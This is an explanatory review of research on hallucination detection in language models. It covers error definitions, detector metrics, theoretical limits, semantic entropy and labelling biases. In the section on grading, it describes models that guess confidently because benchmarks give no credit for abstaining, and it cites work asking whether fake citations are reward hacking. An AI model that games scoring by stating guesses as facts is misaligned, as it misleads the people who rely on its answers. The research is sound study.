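# Detecting and Predicting Factual Errors in Language Model Outputs

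## What a factual error is and how a detector is scored

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue any text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Many of their statements are true, but some are false. For example, a chatbot may give a wrong date, name the wrong target for a drug, or cite a court case that never took place. Researchers usually call these false statements hallucinations, though they disagree about what the word covers.

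Error detection is the task of finding false statements without knowing the right answer beforehand. A detector is any method that scores how likely a claim or a whole answer is to be wrong. Some detectors use the model's uncertainty, for instance by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. Others use the model's activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers, and still others check the claim against documents, databases or a web search.

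### Why false answers read like true ones

A model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a sentence that starts "The Bank of Canada is expected to", where the next word might be "raise" with probability 0.6, "cut" with 0.3 and "hold" with 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so every run produces "raise". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about one run in ten produces "hold". A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks a token other than the most probable one.

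No step in this loop looks up what the bank will do. The probabilities describe which words are likely to come next, and they follow the truth only to the extent that training has made true continuations likely. All three sentences are equally grammatical, and the reader sees only one and does not see the 0.6 probability.

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) measured how little an answer's wording reveals about whether it is right. They took 3,019 short answers that Apple's on-device model had given with high stated confidence, of which 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. They trained a classifier on 15 features that any user can see, such as length, readability, hedging words and the stated confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, the classifier rated the wrong one as more likely to be wrong about 55% of the time. This rate is the AUROC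 (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the usual score for a detector, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Apple's model is small, at about 3 billion parameters, and the answers were short, so the result may not hold for long answers from the strongest models. The same test on three other small models gave scores between 0.54 and 0.64, which suggests that the wording sometimes reveals a little about correctness.

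### False about the world, or false to the document

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies open-domain question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that researchers specify, for every test, what counts as the truth (a document, a database, the world at large) and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

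The word "hallucination" first came into use in machine translation, for output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then extended it to anything the source does not support, even if it is true. A summary that adds a correct fact missing from the article is therefore unfaithful, though it contains no factual error. If the article contains a mistake and the summary copies it, the summary is faithful but wrong. Checking an answer against a document therefore finds factual errors only where the document is correct and covers the point.

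*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead judges an output against what the model had access to in its prompt or training data. Under this definition, a false answer that agrees with the training data is a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. The paper separates the two problems because they have different remedies. Declining to answer more often reduces a model's hallucinations but doesn't add to its knowledge. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so *HalluLens* has to use Wikipedia as a stand-in.

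For someone relying on an answer, the most important sense of "factual error" is a false claim about the world, whatever caused it. A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that can be true or false on its own.

### Errors that change and errors that stay

When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes correctly answer KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answer KRAS G12D, even under identical instructions. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of error a confabulation, meaning a wrong answer that is also arbitrary because it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. The paper distinguishes confabulations from answers that are wrong every time, for example because the training data contained a common misconception. Semantic entropy measures how widely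 repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning, so it can expose confabulations but not errors that the model makes consistently.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common self-consistent errors are. They counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the errors that varied became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Errors that repeated sampling cannot reveal therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

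Later work supports this. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It drew ten new answers for each confident error, and for 68.4% of those errors the new answers repeated the same made-up name or thing. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), all three additional samples supported the error in four of nine cases for a DeepSeek model and two of eight for Claude Sonnet. Those counts are too small to give a rate, but they show that the problem also affects much larger models.

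*MortarBench* (2026), a test on mortgage applications, offers weaker evidence. It poses each question with two different sets of documents and measures how much more likely a second error becomes after a first. The factor is 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and ranges from 3.0 to 10.7 for other models. *MortarBench* concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from fixed false beliefs. That seems too strong, because errors also cluster when some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model has no fixed beliefs and guesses independently each time, but misses 2% of the easy half of a test and 80% of the hard half. The factor would still be about 5. Getting the same wrong answer twice is much better evidence of a fixed false belief than getting two errors that may differ.

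### One word, several measurements

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) audits 91 papers that study text models and have "hallucination" in the title, all from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. In 40% of the papers, the word meant any factual error, and in 35% it meant only an error stated with confidence or made to look plausible. Another 21% used it for output unfaithful to a supplied document, and the remaining 4% for output that contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

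The number of errors counted as hallucinations depends on the definition and on the prompt. Kim and colleagues took questions that two open models had failed to answer correctly and asked each one again in different wordings. They did not count a failure as a hallucination if no rewording produced the right answer and at least one led the model to admit uncertainty. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 98% of the failures counted as hallucinations. When they added an instruction inviting the model to admit that it did not know, the figure was 68% for the same models and questions, so two papers could correctly report different hallucination rates.

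The audit is biased, since its authors sorted the papers themselves and favour one of the definitions. But *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites two earlier reviews that also found no settled usage, one of which covered 103 publications and 171 practitioners.

Researchers also define "confabulation" in different ways. Kim and colleagues use it only for errors that no rewording or sampling setting repairs, and call the repairable ones semantic illusions. The sotorasib error, the standard example of confabulation from a 2024 paper, would count as a semantic illusion under their 2026 definition, even though Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both papers. Below, "confabulation" has its older meaning of a wrong answer that changes when the model is asked again.

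### Before the answer or after it

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, separates detection from prediction. For detection, a model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that this answer is true, P(True). For prediction, it estimates the probability that it knows the answer, P(IK), without seeing a proposed answer.

Predicting errors from the question alone takes less compute than detecting them in a finished answer, because the system can search for documents, pass the question to a better model or decline before it writes anything. But prediction can't distinguish between runs on the same question. If a model gets a question right on 60% of runs, the best possible prediction is a 40% risk of error for every run. A detector that reads the finished answer can in principle distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

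Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, compared predicting errors from the question alone with detecting them once the answer is available. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B on short factual questions, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 from the question alone and 0.83 with the answer. On questions that require combining several facts, the figures were 0.59 and 0.73. But for the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the figure on these harder questions was 0.75 with or without the answer.

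A predictor may also fail to carry over from one subject to another. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained question-only probes on trivia for six open models. The probes scored 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia questions but only 0.50 to 0.60 on school mathematics problems. Probes trained on the mathematics problems did reasonably well, so the models did contain information that predicted errors in mathematics, but the trivia probes relied on a different signal.

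### What the scores mean

To act on a detector's scores, a user must choose a threshold and flag every claim that scores above it. Recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false.

Take 1,000 claims of which 50 are false, and a detector that catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It flags 45 false claims and 95 true ones. Of its 140 flags, 45 are right, a precision of 32%. Roughly two flags in three send a reader off to check something that was true all along. The detector is not especially bad; true claims are just so numerous that a tenth of them outnumbers nearly all the false ones. The same detector on other mixtures gives:

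| False claims per 1,000 | Flags on false claims | Flags on true claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

If the detector outputs only flag or no flag, its AUROC is 0.90 in every row. AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones in pairs, so it does not depend on how rare errors are. Many experiments also balance their data, as Tan and colleagues did by matching errors with an equal number of right answers. This is sensible for comparing detectors, but the precision measured in such a test will fall in a system where one claim in twenty is false. AUROC also summarizes performance over all thresholds, while a reviewer with time for only a few checks uses one strict threshold, where the detector may do better or worse than its average.

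Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers. Of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Pandey and colleagues found that Apple's model had an average stated confidence of 98.8% on factual questions and a calibration error of 70 points.

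Scores can be well calibrated but poor at detecting errors, or the other way around. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Halving every score of a perfect detector leaves its AUROC at 1 but makes the scores wrong as probabilities.

Coverage is the share of answers that a system releases without sending them to human review or abstaining (refusing to answer). If the system in the first example holds back its 140 flagged claims, it releases 860, a coverage of 86%. Only 5 of those are false, so the error rate among released claims drops from 5% to 0.6%. A detector whose flags are mostly mistaken can therefore still remove nine tenths of the errors, but whether it is worth using depends on how much harm it does to hold back 95 true claims. Pandey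 and colleagues raised accuracy on the answers given from 43% to 83% by withholding an answer whenever repeated samples disagreed. Accuracy figures like these should be reported with coverage, because any system can look accurate if it answers almost nothing.

### Counting claims or counting answers

An error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. Liu and colleagues count a whole answer as a hallucination if it contains even one false claim. Suppose that each answer makes 30 claims, each claim has a 1% chance of being false, and errors are independent. A model with this 1% error rate per claim has an error rate per answer of 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

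Treating errors as independent is a simplification. A biography that confuses two people with the same name can get a dozen claims wrong at once. At an average error rate of 1% per claim, the share of thirty-claim answers with at least one error could be anywhere from 1%, if every flawed answer gets all thirty claims wrong, to 30%, if no answer has more than one error.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. Suppose the detector from the first example, which has a 10% false alarm rate, checks an answer containing 30 claims, all of them true. If the false alarms are independent, it has a 96% chance of flagging at least one claim.

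## Mathematical results on which errors are unavoidable and which can be detected

The examples above took a model's error rate and a detector's accuracy as given. Mathematicians have tried to prove limits on both. Their proofs replace language with something much simpler, usually a list of statements that are each true or false, so it is rarely obvious how much of a result applies to a real chatbot.

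Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved the best-known limit on error rates in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most of them worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The limit matters mainly for base models, which have learned to predict text during pretraining but have not yet been through post-training.

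### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid statements, V, and errors, E. They assume that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, but the assumption rules out bad data as an explanation for the result.

They then define a second task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier sees a statement and must judge whether it is valid. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can do this task, because it gives every statement a probability. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is:

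error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is the chance that the model generates an error. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of the training source those statements make up.

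The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. The first is an error that the classifier wrongly accepts. The model generates such an error with probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The second is a valid statement that the classifier wrongly rejects because the model gives it a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model assigns about as much total probability to statements at or below this threshold as the training source does. At most |V| of these statements are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements account for very little of that total and errors make up the rest.

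Suppose a model has learned nothing about some people's birthdays and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all. It catches every error but also rejects every valid date, which gives a misclassification rate of one half. If δ is zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

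The theorem allows for models that never err. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the theorem on a model that always outputs "I don't know". Its misclassification rate is high, but so is δ, because the training source contains many other outputs. A model that only repeats its training examples also avoids errors at the expense of a high δ, since it assigns no probability to true statements it was not trained on. The theorem therefore rules out only models that are calibrated, cannot learn to tell valid statements from errors, and still rarely make errors, so it does not show that errors are inevitable.

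### Facts that appear once in training

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so nobody can work out one person's from another's. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, for such facts, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

The share of training examples whose fact appears only once, called the singleton rate, estimates how often the next example would bring a new fact. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this method. It works because, if one example is removed from the training text at random, the remaining text lacks its fact exactly when that fact appeared once. The predicted errors fall on the unseen facts, and the model may still remember facts it saw once.

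The 2025 paper extends this bound to models that answer questions but may decline to. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should err on at least 20% of birthday questions. The exact bound is the singleton rate minus δ, 2/|E| and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, and it holds with 99% probability. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate in the birthday example is below 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate no higher than about the singleton rate, so calibration alone does not make a higher rate unavoidable.

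The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If 100 training examples mention eight famous people ten times each and twenty others once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 28 people appear only once. The theorem assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Users who ask more about obscure people could see a higher error rate.

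Miao and Kearns tested the relation between errors, singletons and calibration in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). The coefficients varied so much with model type, capacity and data that the researchers relied only on the direction of the relationship. The singleton rate is therefore a poor predictor of a particular model's error rate.

Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so most titles appear in many places, and the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet made-up references have been among the most notorious errors. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there was no statistical reason for these errors or for errors in arithmetic, and suggested limited model capacity as one possible cause. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops that idea by proving that limited memory leads to errors in a closed world where the calibration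 argument does not apply.

The general bound also covers models that are poorly suited to a task. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so after "completely out of" it cannot use an earlier pronoun to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". It must get at least half of such sentences wrong, however much text it is trained on. In a newer example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer is 1. The model processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 spells it out before answering and counts reliably.

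### Why the bound says little about finished systems

The bound is informative only when δ is small. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it rewards a model for giving high probability to real text. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a constant and rescaling the rest would improve its score. Successful training should leave no such easy improvement.

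Post-training has other goals and can make δ large. The inequality remains true, but its right-hand side may then be zero or negative. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never errs. It uses a calculator and a database of answers to fixed questions, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites proofs that no computable model can learn every true function. These proofs are compatible with the calculator example because that system doesn't attempt every question.

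However, abstention can also withhold many correct answers. The same paper simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of answers wrong. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding uncertain answers also withholds 52% of the correct ones. The bound on base models can't be used to estimate this loss, which depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model that generates statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce errors whether or not it is calibrated. They also fixed a weakness in one version of the 2023 bound, which guaranteed nothing once the training text was large enough. But they still assume, as the earlier work did, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for facts such as what a stranger ate for lunch, but wrong for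 arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule and apply it to new numbers.

Adding a search engine also breaks the assumption, since the system is no longer limited to what its training text contained. The number of errors that remain then has to be measured. Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't solve every problem, because it doesn't help a model count letters and sometimes finds nothing, in which case the usual way of grading models still rewards a guess.

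### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors. A year later, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four benchmarks and found that none rewarded abstaining.

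Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the results show how much the scoring matters. The last two columns give scores per 100 questions, calculated from the first three columns with one or three points subtracted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
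| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |

On accuracy alone o4-mini wins, with almost four times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 version). A model with a 60% chance of being right should then abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. With an 80% chance, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer.

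School exams and machine learning have long penalized wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty and build it into the benchmarks that developers already compete on. The *Nature* version tests this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a safeguard that asks each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the prompt gave no scoring rule, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, Gemini's from 71% to 61%. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

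*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to training instead of testing. The model states a confidence with its answer, and the reward averages over many possible thresholds. If all thresholds are equally likely, the reward is the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. When an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating 60%.

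The argument about grading proves which strategy gets the best test score, but not that tests are why deployed models guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for not abstaining, without separating them by experiment. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

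Wei Xing, an academic writing for The Conversation, doubts that better benchmarks would be enough. He argues that users want confident answers, and that companies have to pay for the extra computation needed to work out whether a model is sure enough to answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. Even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly may therefore have to guess how much an error matters to the person asking.

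### Whether a detector can learn from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study hallucination detectors in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They assume that the true statements form a set K, which belongs to a known list of candidate sets. The detector sees the true statements one by one, in any order and possibly with repeats, and can also check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each step, it guesses whether every statement the model would produce is in K. It succeeds if only finitely many of its guesses are wrong.

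Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when a learner could identify K from true examples. In the 1960s, E. Mark Gold showed that such identification is impossible for many collections of sets. To see why, suppose all statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model asserts every one of them. Either all the statements are true, or only a finite set of them is.

An adversary shows the detector statement 1 repeatedly. If only statement 1 is true, the model is wrong to count the rest as true, so the detector must eventually report errors. The adversary then shows statements 2, 3, 4 and so on until the detector changes its verdict, which it must do in case every statement is true. Then the adversary repeats old statements until the verdict changes again. If this goes on forever, every statement appears, so the model was right, yet the detector never settles. The underlying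 problem is that true examples never contradict a guess that counts too much as true, which *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) calls over-generalization.

The paper's example is mistaken, though this does not affect the theorem. The paper states that no detector exists when the candidate truths are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. But the greatest common divisor of the numbers shown so far soon identifies the right candidate, which a detector can then use to check for errors.

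Detection becomes possible for every countable list of candidates if every possible statement eventually appears with a label, true or false. The detector checks whether the model would produce each statement labelled false, and reports errors as soon as it finds one. Karbasi and colleagues take this result as support for training detectors on expert-labelled mistakes. That reading seems generous, because the detector catches an error only after somebody has labelled that very statement false, while a useful detector must judge claims that nobody has labelled. The paper leaves open how many labels a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

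The verdict also covers everything a model could produce. As Kalai and Vempala note, a model that gives every string some probability will sometimes err, so the verdict is already known for most real models. Users instead need to know which claims in an answer are doubtful, and a detector can help with that even if it makes many mistakes. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that a model's internal signals can still be predictive on average despite the impossibility result.

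*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) shows that if a detector gives each claim a perfectly calibrated probability of being true, and a system releases only claims that score at least 0.9, then on average at least 90% of the released claims are true. This does not guarantee how many true claims the system releases. If the detector is calibrated but never scores a claim above 0.7, the system releases nothing.

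## Experiments on uncertainty in a model's outputs

A calibrated score for each claim would let a system control its error rate, but researchers first have to find a score that correlates with whether the claim is true. The easiest source is the model's own output. A detector can use the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, ask the model whether its answer is right, or repeat the question and see whether the answer changes. These uncertainty signals need no reference document, and most need no labelled examples. They work only to the extent that the model is less certain when it is wrong.

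### Signals from one answer

A model computes token probabilities as it writes an answer, so a detector can use them without running the model again. Suppose the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. This product shrinks as answers get longer, whether or not they are right, so most detectors use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.71 here. Perplexity is 1 divided by that mean, or 1.4, and a higher perplexity means a less certain answer. Farquhar and colleagues note that this correction for length has some success in practice but little theory behind it.

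Token entropy uses the whole distribution at each step, not just the probability of the chosen token. If the candidate tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measured in nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability. In the Bank of Canada example, where "raise", "cut" and "hold" had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 nats. An even split among the three words would give 1.10. A detector can average the entropy over the answer or take the highest value.

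Both signals mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model may have no uncertainty about which city is the capital of France and still split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

Asking the model whether its answer is true avoids this problem. In the version of P(True) that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the model first samples several answers. A prompt then lists these answers, followed by the model's most probable answer, and asks whether that answer is "(a) True" or "(b) False". The score is the probability of the token "a". The prompt can also contain up to 20 solved examples, which makes the method partly supervised.

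Stated confidence is simpler still, because the model just writes a percentage next to its answer. This works through any chat interface, including those that hide token probabilities. But the percentage is itself generated text, and training doesn't necessarily tie it to accuracy. The stated confidence of the Apple model described earlier averaged 98.8% on factual questions, and scores so close together make it hard to tell right answers from wrong ones.

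### Agreement among sampled answers

Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT in 2023. It samples several additional answers from a model and scores the original answer by how much they disagree with it. The idea is that the answers will agree on facts the model has learned well and vary where it is guessing. Some versions measure agreement by counting shared words. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used a version with ten additional samples and a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier trained to judge whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

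Semantic entropy also starts from repeated samples but measures how the samples spread over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. They also draw one answer at temperature 0.1, treat it as the model's best attempt, and mark it right or wrong.

The next step groups the ten samples by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. Entailment in one direction isn't enough, since "on 1 October 1998" entails "in 1998" but not the reverse. The algorithm takes the answers in turn, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group when none matches. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment, after finding that it agreed well with human raters.

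The semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where the sum runs over the meanings c. In the full version, P(c) comes from the token probabilities of the sampled answers with that meaning, rescaled so that all the groups add up to 1. In the discrete version, P(c) is simply the share of samples in the group, so the method needs nothing but text.

Suppose ten answers about the target of sotorasib split into six for KRAS G12C, three for KRAS G12D and one for EGFR. The discrete semantic entropy is

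−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats.

This figure would be the same if the six correct answers were all worded differently. If all ten answers had different meanings, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30.

Now suppose all ten answers are KRAS G12D, which is wrong. There is one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is zero. Ten correct answers would also give zero, so no entropy threshold can separate the two cases.

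Even when all the sampled answers agree, the model may still give a different answer on other runs. If another answer turns up in 5% of runs, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Drawing more samples helps detect errors that the model makes on only some runs, but not errors that it makes on every run.

A second limitation is that semantic entropy gives one score to the question rather than scoring each answer. In the example with three meanings, the score is 0.90 whether the system returns the majority answer, KRAS G12C, or EGFR, which appears in only one sample. SelfCheckGPT distinguishes the two answers because four of the ten samples contradict KRAS G12C and nine contradict EGFR.

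Grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the full date and others only the year, so the algorithm put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

### The 2024 test of semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 400 questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and elementary mathematics problems. They withheld the passages that normally come with some of these questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had the passages. Six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered each question in a single sentence.

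Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping by meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' final activations. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well as the full one. P(True) improved as models grew, so Farquhar and colleagues expected it to become more competitive.

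They also argued that confabulations must be a principal kind of error, because a method that catches only confabulations did better than the trained classifier, which could in principle catch other kinds too. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the classifier had at most 400 training examples per dataset and may have been weak.

Longer text needs more steps, because two biographies of the same person can mention different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. To score a claim, they computed the semantic entropy of the new answers and the original claim together for each question, then averaged over the questions. This score ranked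 false claims above true ones better than P(True) or a plain request to check the claim. However, after the system rejected the riskiest 20% of claims, P(True) gave slightly better accuracy on the rest.

### Scores that depended on the labels

To calculate an AUROC, researchers must first label each answer right or wrong, and they usually automate this when there are thousands of answers. They often use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital city of the country France is Paris", only one of the answer's nine words matches, and the ROUGE-L score is 0.2. Under the usual cutoff of 0.3, this correct answer is labelled a hallucination.

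Long answers are therefore more likely to be labeled "wrong", and many detectors also give them higher risk scores. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) showed that such shared biases systematically distort the results, since the detector and the label can agree for reasons unrelated to truth.

In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues measured how much the labelling method matters. They took answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to questions from three datasets and labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge of meaning. Only the labels changed, not the scores the detectors gave the answers. The table gives average AUROCs. Eigenscore represents methods that measure how much the activations differ between samples.

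| Model and detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Llama, semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Llama, Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Mistral, perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Mistral, semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Mistral, Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 |

The largest fall was for perplexity with Mistral on one dataset, from 0.852 to 0.584. *The Illusion of Progress* calls this a drop of 45.9%, but it divides the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing scores 0.5. The detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. On Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better with the new labels.

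Three people also labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include cases where the two automatic labels conflicted. They agreed that the answer was wrong for 40% of those labelled wrong by ROUGE-L and 74% of those labelled wrong by the judge. Both methods probably do better on ordinary answers, because the sample favoured disputed cases, but the judge's improved labels still contain many mistakes.

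Wrong answers tended to be longer even under the judge's labels, so Janiak and colleagues tested length as a detector. With five example answers in the prompt, the average length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on Llama and 0.71 on Mistral. Semantic entropy, which also requires judging entailment, reached 0.77 and 0.73, a gain of only 0.02 on Mistral. Length did better than semantic entropy on only one of the six combinations of model and dataset and tied on another, so the results support "rival" more than "exceed" in the paper's statement that simple length measures "rival or exceed" semantic entropy.

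Some later comparisons still use ROUGE-L to label answers. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a cutoff of 0.5, which rejects even more long answers than 0.3 does. It reported averages on three older models of 0.75 to 0.77 for semantic entropy and 0.68 to 0.73 for P(False), the opposite of P(True).

Prompts can also distort a test. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detectors on six collections of questions. Four of the collections, as commonly used, put both the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of these four, a simple comparison of the two texts, with no access to the model, scored 0.98. On RAGTruth, a collection without this leak, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

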